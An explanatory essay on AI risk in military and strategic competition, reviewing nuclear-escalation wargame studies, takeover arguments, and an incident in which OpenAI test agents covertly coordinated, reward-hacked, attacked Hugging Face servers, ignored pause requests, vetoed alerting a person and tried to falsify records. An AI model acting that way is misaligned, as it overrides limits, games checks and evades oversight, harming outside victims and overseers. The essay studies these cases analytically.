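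### How often AI models choose nuclear weapons

Researchers have tried to find out what AI would advise by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early experiment in which eight simulated nations interacted for 14 days. One model controlled all eight nations in each simulation. Every day, each nation could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

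All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant move towards de-escalation over the 14 days. They also built up their armed forces, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in 0.21 per cent of its actions in the neutral scenario, or 1.2 nuclear strikes per 14-day simulation. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, and its output included "We have it! Let's use it" as the explanation for one strike.

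Payne's later simulation was closer to a real crisis between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both players moved at the same time and could announce one action while choosing another. In 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level moves, an accident made the action more severe than the player had intended, and the opponent did not know it was an accident.

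Payne reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be too high, because it seems to count every move above a certain level, including one that only threatens a larger attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of an accident. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, and when a model made a nuclear move, its opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

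In this game, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so a model that played well would escalate. In an earlier study by the same researcher, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose "escalate" only once in more than 700 decisions about three international disputes. The difference suggests that a study's design can affect its results as much as the models do.

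Two studies from August 2026 tested single decisions instead of long games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country that could destroy a rival without risking retaliation. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 9,514 versions of 151 expert-written scenarios, five times each. About half of the scenarios involved escalation.

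| Study | What the models decided | Nuclear result |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Daily actions of eight nations | 0 to 0.2% of actions, or about 7% for the model without safety training |
| Payne | Moves in a two-sided crisis | Reported use in 95% of games |
| Touchent | One final move | Launches in 0 to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | One answer per question | Use in under 2% of escalation answers, threats in 8 to 22% |

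These percentages are not directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear, nearly half of games of that length would include at least one nuclear move. A model that almost always shows restraint in single answers could therefore be dangerous in a long crisis.

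Touchent's scenario gave models even more reason to attack than Payne's did. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win, did not mention civilians, and guaranteed that a launch would bring victory. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every scenario and language. The result shows that these models will follow amoral rules all the way to a launch, but it is weak evidence of what they would advise when the enemy can fire back.

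### Whether people would have chosen differently

A high rate of escalation by AI models means little unless we know what people would have done in the same situation. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison. They asked 214 national security experts in 48 teams to handle a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. Each team received a briefing that included an order to avoid escalation, then chose from a total of 21 actions over two rounds.

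GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models did so for fewer actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose to let an AI weapon pick targets automatically more often than the experts did. But all three models tended to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, and the second round showed no clear pattern. Payne describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues say only that the models "can be more aggressive", which fits their mixed results better.

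The models were poor at imitating disagreement. Telling them that some players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated teams' choices, and the simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. A real adviser is often most useful when he objects to what everyone else wants, so a model that simulates too little disagreement would be a poor substitute.

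Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, so their study cannot show whether the models they tested were more or less aggressive than officials would be. Nobody appears to have repeated Lamparth and colleagues' comparison using the models in the 2026 studies.

### How easily the advice changes

The strongest finding across these studies is that small changes can greatly alter a model's advice. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely crossed the nuclear threshold and never won against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75 per cent of them. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

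Language can also affect whether a model launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning in Touchent's scenario, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent also kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. But 37 per cent is almost the same as the rate without any instruction, so the results may reflect the added sentence as much as the use of Japanese.

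Models can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States. This may reflect differences in countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. A quarter of the answers the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

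### What a simulated choice can show

A model's choice in one of these simulations is weak evidence of what would happen in a real command. The models mostly received clear rules and a short list of options, while real leaders can wait, ask for more information or call an ally. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 19 per cent of escalation answers, often to combine options or add conditions. A military would also give a model its own instructions, documents and tools, which could make its advice safer or more dangerous than in the tests.

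The models may also have treated the scenarios as games. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. But Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, and some still used nuclear weapons, so treating the scenario as a game cannot explain every case. In a real command, people who knew that real lives were at stake would also have to accept a model's recommendation.

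The studies still show that one reassuring test is not enough to establish that a model is safe. GPT-5.2 would have looked safe if tested only without deadlines, and real crises often have them. A simulation can reveal that a model is capable of giving terrible advice, but even many good answers do not rule out a bad one under different conditions.

They also show that replacing one model with another can change the advice an army receives. The Chinese model GLM chose nuclear options in 23 per cent of escalation answers, compared with 8 per cent for ERNIE, which is also Chinese. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models in 2026 because of a dispute over contract terms. There is no public evidence that it compared how the old and new models advise in a crisis.

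A better experiment would give two groups of officers the same crisis, provide only one group with an AI adviser, and compare their decisions. That would show whether officers follow escalatory advice or become more careful when they see it. Jensen and colleagues call for research of this kind. Without it, the simulations can show what a model might recommend but not how likely a commander would be to follow the recommendation.

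## Modelling the risk as a single autonomous system

In the crisis simulations, an AI model recommended actions to people who could have ignored its advice. The classic argument for modelling the risk as a single autonomous system is that a capable system could have aims its makers did not intend, that most aims would give it reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and that a large enough lead would let it defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

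### From unintended aims to dominance

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant planner could therefore devote itself to counting grains of sand. Bostrom thinks people resist this idea because they imagine other minds as too much like their own. He cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines that showed monstrous aliens carrying off attractive women, which assumed that aliens would share the artist's taste.

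The thesis shows that unintended aims are possible, not that developers are likely to create them. Some critics reject even the possibility, because they expect a highly intelligent mind to recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever ability this takes. A more practical objection is that AI systems may not have final goals at all. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, notes that Bostrom seems to assume goals that are stable and override everything else. Today's language models can change their choices when someone rewords the question, so they may have no such goals.

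Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. A sand-counting system could count more with more computers, and it would have reason to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would stop the counting. Critics reject the thesis for systems with short, narrow tasks, since a program that translates one letter gains almost nothing by seizing a data centre. A system can also have a reason to seek power without being inclined or able to do so.

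Yudkowsky developed much of the argument about a decisive lead. In a 2008 essay he suggested that an AI able to improve its own design might quickly advance far beyond human ability, much as a nuclear chain reaction takes off once each split atom splits more than one other. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him that year, expected improvements to spread among many projects, so none would get far ahead. Self-improvement might also be slow if it required new chips, electricity and long experiments.

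In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | What it supports | Where critics object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans become feasible | 65% | Capability | Progress may be slower |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Capability | Narrower tools may be enough |
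| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | Unintended aims | Ordinary training may work well enough |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | Power-seeking | Developers may fix smaller failures first |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Prevailing over everyone else | People and other AI systems may fight back |
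| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The size of the stakes | Human control may not be all that matters |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Someone who considers the first two premises settled would get about 10 per cent by multiplying the rest. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 per cent. The calculation is mainly useful for finding where people disagree.

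In Carlsmith's version, many systems could each take some power until people had too little left, so no single system has to dominate the world. This makes his argument easier to defend than Yudkowsky's, but also less of a single-system argument.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned goals. The best candidate since then is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

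OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to isolate from one another and the internet. Each had to attack an assigned program in a specified way and retrieve a code as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

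METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Although nobody had ordered an attack, about 700 of the agents joined one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

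The agents got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Other agents later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in without knowing who was behind it.

Most of the agents could already work out the codes, but their reasoning suggests that they expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained them. They searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool that grader. But OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

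METR found that, in the text the agents produced as they worked through the problem, many described the attack as outside their task and some called it unethical. This contradicts an earlier report by Fortune that the AI did not know it was hacking. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew still joined in. A few refused. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person, and only three to six that considered it.

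The number of messages is better established than the agents' motives. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact the report, although the investigators said it had disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and too much text to read themselves, so they used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The basic facts are much more certain, because Hugging Face detected the break-in independently and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failure.

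### How much of the argument the incident supports

The incident supports the claim about unintended aims, though these aims were less alien than counting sand, since the agents were trying to pass the test they had been given. OpenAI calls their behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend. It found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat again.

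The incident also supports the idea of instrumental convergence, because agents with different tasks collected passwords and access that might be useful to all of them. The investigators used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66. Nobody checked these classifications carefully.

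Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help the others. One message asked for an agent's consent to "permadeath". This fits a qualification about self-preservation in Bostrom's paper. He wrote that software able to copy itself need not value any particular copy if its goals survive elsewhere.

Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the main model. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the incident the first real-world case of loss of control, but that its immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI had run the agents without many of its normal safeguards. In later tests, the setup it uses for ChatGPT could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its existing monitoring software would have raised the alarm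 more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

That supports critics who expect ordinary precautions to work if companies take them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what it meant.

### Whether many copies are one system

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the agents count as one system depends on what an analyst wants to know.

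It makes sense to treat the copies as one system when fixing the problem. They shared the same training and flaws, so OpenAI could disable nearly all of them by locking away one set of files. Shared flaws also remove a safeguard that human groups have. If 700 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than one in a thousand. But if one copy of a model is unlikely to report the others, the rest probably are too, although some of these agents also had no obvious way to contact a person. An army that runs thousands of copies of one model could face the same problem.

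It is better to treat the copies as a group when predicting what they will do next. They split up work, overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. One agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a dataset. After a case of mistaken identity, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. OpenAI says the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence" and calls it an ecosystem.

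Bostrom suggested in 2012 that a population of copies might work like a "functional soup", in which agents are better distinguished by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. By that standard, the agents were partly one system. They had separate tasks but came to share the aim of fooling the grader, and some gave up their own chances for it. They mostly cooperated, so they were not an ecosystem of rivals adapting under competition. However, a second model also took part, which shows that such cooperation does not require identical copies.

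### Wars in which people chose the aims

The single-system model explains the wartime cases poorly. American commanders wanted to hit thousands of targets in Iran, Israeli officers lowered the threshold for putting people on a target list, and a team in Yemen wanted a guided missile. In each case, people chose the aim and used software to pursue it. A consultant in Mali had the warrant check removed from part of a surveillance system, and a more obedient Claude would have made his work easier.

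Alignment could still reduce some of this misuse, depending on whose intentions an AI system follows. If Claude had followed Anthropic's rules more reliably, it would have refused more of the Yemeni team's disguised requests. But that would not help when the developer approves of the use or the user can switch to another model. It would also have done little to correct the outdated military record that led to the strike on the school in Minab.

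Even the attack on Hugging Face depended partly on human decisions. OpenAI chose to test hacking skills with reduced safeguards and gave the agents large budgets to keep trying. Describing the incident only as the work of an AI system with the wrong aims leaves out why so many agents had the chance to act on those aims.

The model can also lead people to blame one powerful AI for unrelated failures. In November 2026, technical problems hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said an unnamed contact believed superintelligence could be responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The explanations that emerged were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. A similar guess during a war could lead a government to overlook a real attacker or blame the wrong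 one.

### The reply from future capability

Defenders of the single-system model reply that past misuse provides little evidence about more capable systems. A spy can benefit from a fairly weak AI model, but such a model could not take over the world whatever its aims. The record would therefore contain plenty of misuse and no takeovers even if the defenders were right about the future.

This is a good reason not to treat the wartime cases as proof that the model is wrong. But the model's defenders could give the same reply after any number of years without a takeover, so it needs support from predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to making one in September, when he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.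 Because he said "could", a year without such a takeover would weaken his warning but not refute it.

Smaller trends may be more informative. OpenAI found that severe unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. If that continued in stronger models despite better training, it would support the defenders. Not every new failure clearly supports them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI thought the behaviour might have come from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but was unsure.

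Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, still considers the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "near zero", according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). His company was the victim of the attack, but it also depends on the free sharing of AI models, which fear of catastrophe could restrict. Exame sensibly points out that an incident like this cannot show how likely a future catastrophe is. This limit applies to both Amodei's warning and Delangue's reassurance.

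Defenders also reply to people who stress competition that a race could itself produce the single dominant system. Developers and armies that fear falling behind may skip tests, and Carlsmith lists competition among the main risk factors for the release of dangerous systems. A close race would normally leave several rivals with similar abilities, but one could pull far ahead if AI began to speed up its own development. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer is three months ahead of its rival. Its system would be about 1.7 times as capable if capability doubled every four months, but about 90 times as capable if it doubled every two weeks. Hanson's objection still applies if rivals can copy or steal the improvements.

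### Alignment, containment and limits on developers

People who accept the single-system model want developers to build AI systems that have the intended aims, contain those systems in case that fails, and limit how quickly the most capable developers advance. OpenAI announced measures of all three kinds after the attack.

To improve alignment, OpenAI is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This addresses the causes OpenAI found, but a model could learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training. To improve containment, OpenAI is isolating its test computers more strictly and monitoring the reasoning of its stronger models. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring a model's written reasoning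 works only while that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. The Hugging Face agents were already trying to falsify records of their actions, apparently to fool the grader rather than people.

OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned training run was on hold when it published its findings. Amodei has called for a slower pace across the industry, and Platformer reports that METR's findings renewed debate about whether lawmakers should work faster on ways to control that pace. Limits on a few leading companies are easier to enforce than limits on everyone who uses AI. But OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so such limits may mainly give developers time to improve alignment and containment.

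Containment is especially difficult for armies. A company can test an agent on computers with no connection to the outside world, but an agent that defends a military network or helps plan strikes needs access to real systems to be useful.

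## Modelling the risk as a competitive ecosystem

The ecosystem model covers the danger that would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. Researchers have developed several versions of it, mostly about companies and AI agents rather than armies, and they disagree about how the harm arises.

### Harm without a single culprit

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to stay away.

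Critch's main story is about companies that buy software to make management decisions. Those that automate less fall behind. Eventually the most automated companies trade mainly with one another, regulators lose track of them, and they use up resources that people need to survive. Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. All three versions end the same way because competition drives them, so fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

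Critics object that software that served a company's owners would warn them and would not use up their water and air, so the story is about ordinary misalignment. Critch has replied that the owners themselves would tell the software to stop consulting them, because each consultation takes time that competitors save. Every board would want the others to slow down, but they would fail to reach a deal. Generals could plausibly drop a lawyer's review of each target for the same reason. But the story depends heavily on bargaining failing, and rivals do sometimes reach agreements.

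Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, study AI agents that deal with one another directly. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but get in each other's way. Two allied drone fleets might each leave the same stretch of coast for the other to patrol.
- Conflict happens when agents with different aims miss a settlement that both would have preferred to a fight.
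- Collusion happens when agents cooperate although people need them to compete or to check one another.

One of their case studies of collusion is the German petrol market. Economists found that profit margins rose once competing stations had all adopted pricing software, without any manager having to agree a price with anyone. An army that used one agent to check another's proposed targets would also have to worry about the two colluding. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together had never been told to cooperate on an attack.

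*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and other institutions bit by bit, without any single breakthrough in AI, because there are incentives to use AI wherever it does a job better. War is a possible example. Governments have usually needed soldiers and taxpayers to fight wars, which gives the public some influence over them. A government whose pilots and analysts were mostly software would need the public less. No army is close to that point, and people still fly most of the drones in Ukraine.

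*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, along with a similar one, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose control. That assumption looks doubtful in a large war, which could cut off the chips, electricity and skilled people that progress depends on.

The three accounts lead to different remedies. Better-designed agents could prevent many of the failures that Hammond and colleagues describe. Critch thinks well-behaved AI systems are valuable but probably insufficient, and also wants to reduce competitive pressure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the effort to prevent gradual loss of control would have to come after development, as societies absorb the technology.

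### A race in which knowledge can hurt

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the most precise model of competition. The model combines the two pictures of the danger, because several teams race to build one extremely powerful AI and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so with an enmity of 0.5 a rival's success is worth half as much as its own.

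In an example with five teams, enmity is 0.5, maximum capability is 1, and no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that lowers its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. Because a rival's safe victory is worth half as much to the team as its own, the gain from winning in a rival's place is half the safety level. But the team also adds a point of risk in the one case in five in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when half the safety level equals one fifth, which gives a safety level of 0.4. All five teams choose this level, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

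The table below applies the paper's formulas to other cases with the same enmity. Taking risks helps a team a great deal when the maximum capability is 1, but skill mostly decides the race when the maximum is 5.

| What each team knows | Maximum 1, two teams | Maximum 1, five teams | Maximum 5, two teams | Maximum 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
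| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams to the race usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is a race decided mostly by skill in which each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, only weak teams take risks with safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

In the model, knowing more about capabilities never makes the race safer than knowing nothing. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows nothing has less idea what it would gain by doing so. Arms control usually relies on openness, but this result casts doubt only on openness about capabilities. The model doesn't test whether it helps to let rivals confirm that each has kept its precautions, because its teams have no way to do that. Armstrong and colleagues also admit that secrecy can make it harder to build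 trust.

The model fits a race between AI developers better than it fits a war. In the model, one winner takes everything and each team chooses its safety level once. Armies, however, face one another for years, and several of them can cause disasters.

### Two armies and the time they spend checking

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another country feel less safe. The second country responds, the first feels threatened in turn, and both may end up less secure although neither wanted a fight. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and countries can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

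AI targeting software is hard to classify in this way because a program that finds missile launchers could help an army stop a barrage or begin a war. The precautions taken in using it are also hard to observe, since satellite images can reveal the number of tanks but not how long an officer spends on a target file.

In an invented example, two armies each choose between careful and hasty review of their targets. The first number in each cell is Army A's payoff and the second is Army B's. Higher numbers are better.

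| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for being hasty. If B is hasty, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for being hasty. Haste is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both choose haste and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans used the same term for the position of governments that want responsible limits on military AI but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do.

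The dilemma depends on the payoff of 4 for being the only hasty army. Haste can hurt even a winning army, which may waste missiles on empty buildings or lose allies after bombing a school. If such harms cut that payoff to 2.5, care becomes the best response to care. Haste is still the best response to haste, so fear could still push both armies into it. But each army would now choose care if it had good reason to believe that the other was being careful. A general who exaggerates the value of speed could therefore create a dilemma that doesn't exist under the real payoffs.

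With the original payoffs, repeating the game can give both armies a reason to stay careful. Suppose there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, and each army stays careful until the other is hasty, after which it is hasty for good. An army that stays careful can expect ten rounds at 3 points each, or 30 in total. One that switches to haste at the start gets 4 points in the first round and 2 in each later round, of which there are nine on average, for a total of 22. Staying careful earns at least as many points as switching if the chance of another round is 50 per cent or more.

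Soldiers have cooperated in this way in real wars. The political scientist Robert Axelrod described how British and German units in the First World War, facing each other from the same trenches for weeks, often avoided shooting to kill because the other side could retaliate. Their commanders eventually disrupted these truces by ordering raids.

Repetition does much less to encourage care if haste is hard to see. If an army notices its rival's haste one round late, care is the better choice only if the chance of another round is at least 71 per cent. A careful army can also hit a civilian building by mistake, and the enemy may take this for haste and act hastily in return. An army that expects one decisive war has little reason to think about later rounds.

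Verification can change the result even if the armies meet only once. Suppose inspectors catch a hasty army half the time and other countries then impose a penalty worth 3 points. The average penalty for haste is then 1.5 points. Against a careful rival, a hasty army now gets 2.5 points instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. Against a hasty rival, it gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by being careful. Both armies therefore choose care, as they would with any average penalty above 1 point.

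The difficulty is finding something inspectors can check. They would probably need logs showing how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one. Those logs could reveal how an army finds its targets, so few governments would share them with an enemy. A neutral body might publish only averages, but it would still have to make sure the logs were real.

### Thirty actors with a small risk each

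Competition among many actors can be dangerous even if each of them is fairly safe. Suppose 30 armies, armed groups and companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 45 per cent.

| Change | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
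|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| One actor becomes perfectly safe | 44% |
| A shared supplier removes the risk for ten actors | 33% |
| Every actor halves its risk | 26% |

Making one actor perfectly safe takes years of work in practice, and in this example it lowers the total risk by about one percentage point. This small reduction is the main numerical argument for the ecosystem model. It also explains why regulators might focus on suppliers, since an improvement by one supplier can reach ten customers at once.

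That improvement would last only while customers stayed with the supplier, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within months of its dispute with Anthropic. It would also prevent accidents better than deliberate attacks, because a supplier can fix a model that mistakes a clinic for a barracks, but an army that wants to bomb the clinic can find it without the model.

### When the same model fails everywhere

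Shared suppliers also undermine the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose ten of the 30 actors use the same model, and their 2 per cent risk comes entirely from a flaw in it that would make all ten cause a disaster in the same year. The chance of at least one disaster falls from 45 to about 35 per cent, because ten separate risks have become one. The average number of actors that cause a disaster each year is still 0.6, but the chance that ten or more do so in the same year rises from about one in five billion to at least 2 per cent.

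Which situation is worse depends on whether the world copes better with scattered disasters or rare clusters of them. Ten simultaneous failures are probably more than ten times as bad as one, because hospitals, diplomats and allied armies could not deal with them one at a time. If ten countries' warning systems reported the same false attack, each government might also take the others' alarm as confirmation.

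A shared model can weaken review within a single army for the same reason. Suppose one program proposes targets, another looks for civilians and a third checks the legal file, and each misses one dangerous error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error about one time in a thousand. If they run on one model and tend to miss the same errors, that rate could be close to one in ten.

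Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains that agents that fail together can look exactly like agents that agree because they are right. An officer who sees three checks and no warnings would have trouble telling which has happened. When all three checks use the same model, an enemy who found a decoy or hidden instruction that fooled it could fool all three at once, and could use the same trick against every other army with that model.

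Rivals that depend on one AI system may choose their own aims, but they share its faults, as copies of a single system do, which brings the two models of the danger closer together. Nobody has published a list of which armies use which models, so it is hard to judge how common this dependence is. The Pentagon's use of several suppliers protects it against one company's refusal and perhaps against one company's errors, although rival models trained on much the same text may make some of the same mistakes.

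### Objections to the ecosystem model

The calculation with 30 actors assumes they are equally dangerous, but a few states and suppliers may account for most of the danger. Suppose two of the 30 each have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the other 28 have only 0.5 per cent each. The chance of at least one disaster is again about 44 per cent. Making the two dangerous actors safe would cut it to 13 per cent, whereas making the other 28 safe would cut it only to 36 per cent.

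The documented bombing looks more like this unequal case, since the United States and Israel used AI in campaigns against thousands of targets, while the missile team in Yemen is not known to have deployed anything. The risk from hacking seems less concentrated, because Anthropic's study of banned accounts found only a weak link between a user's skill and the rest of the risk score. Defenders of the ecosystem model can accept unequal risks, since two rivals are enough for a security dilemma, but they would then have to give up the claim that fixing any one actor achieves almost nothing.

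Critics also point out that rivalry produces defences. Ukraine learned to intercept Shahed drones because Russia kept sending them, and security companies compete to catch hackers. In the example with 30 actors, no actor can stop a disaster caused by another. If defences stopped half of these disasters, the total risk would fall to 26 per cent, the same as if every actor had halved its own risk.

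Deterrence may also help. Fear of retaliation probably discouraged the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, and several rivals with similar AI might deter one another, or unite against a single system that escaped control. But deterrence does little to prevent accidents, and it works badly when a victim can't tell who attacked, a growing problem with AI-assisted hacking. Defences can also worsen the security dilemma, because a well-defended country has less to fear from starting a war. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason.

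A more basic objection is that the model can explain any outcome, so it can't be used to predict which one will occur. Competition could explain why an army speeds up its reviews, but competition for allies and public approval could also explain why it slows them down.

Supporters of the ecosystem model can make it testable by saying in advance what they would not expect to see. If the model is right, an army should cut its review time soon after a rival speeds up, and armies without such a rival should change less. Customers should also quickly replace a supplier that refuses a job, and successful methods should spread from strong actors to weak ones.

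The evidence for the model is mixed so far. Customers replaced suppliers that refused, and in Ukraine each side changed its drones in response to the other's countermeasures. But the American and Israeli cases fit the model poorly, because the pressure for speed came from their own leaders, and neither Iran nor Hamas is known to have had a targeting system that could rival Maven or Lavender. There is still no public evidence that Mexican cartels have the cheap terminal guidance used in Ukraine. This technology, at least, is therefore spreading to weak actors more slowly than a simple version of the model would predict.

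Review times would provide the most direct test, but armies do not publish them.

### Changing the incentives

People who accept the ecosystem model want to change the conditions under which actors compete. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between rivals, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. For armies, the nearest equivalents are direct lines of communication for explaining accidents, agreed minimum standards for reviewing targets, and a way to check that the other side meets them. Pausing one leading developer looks less useful than in the single-system model, because its rivals would catch up unless they paused too.

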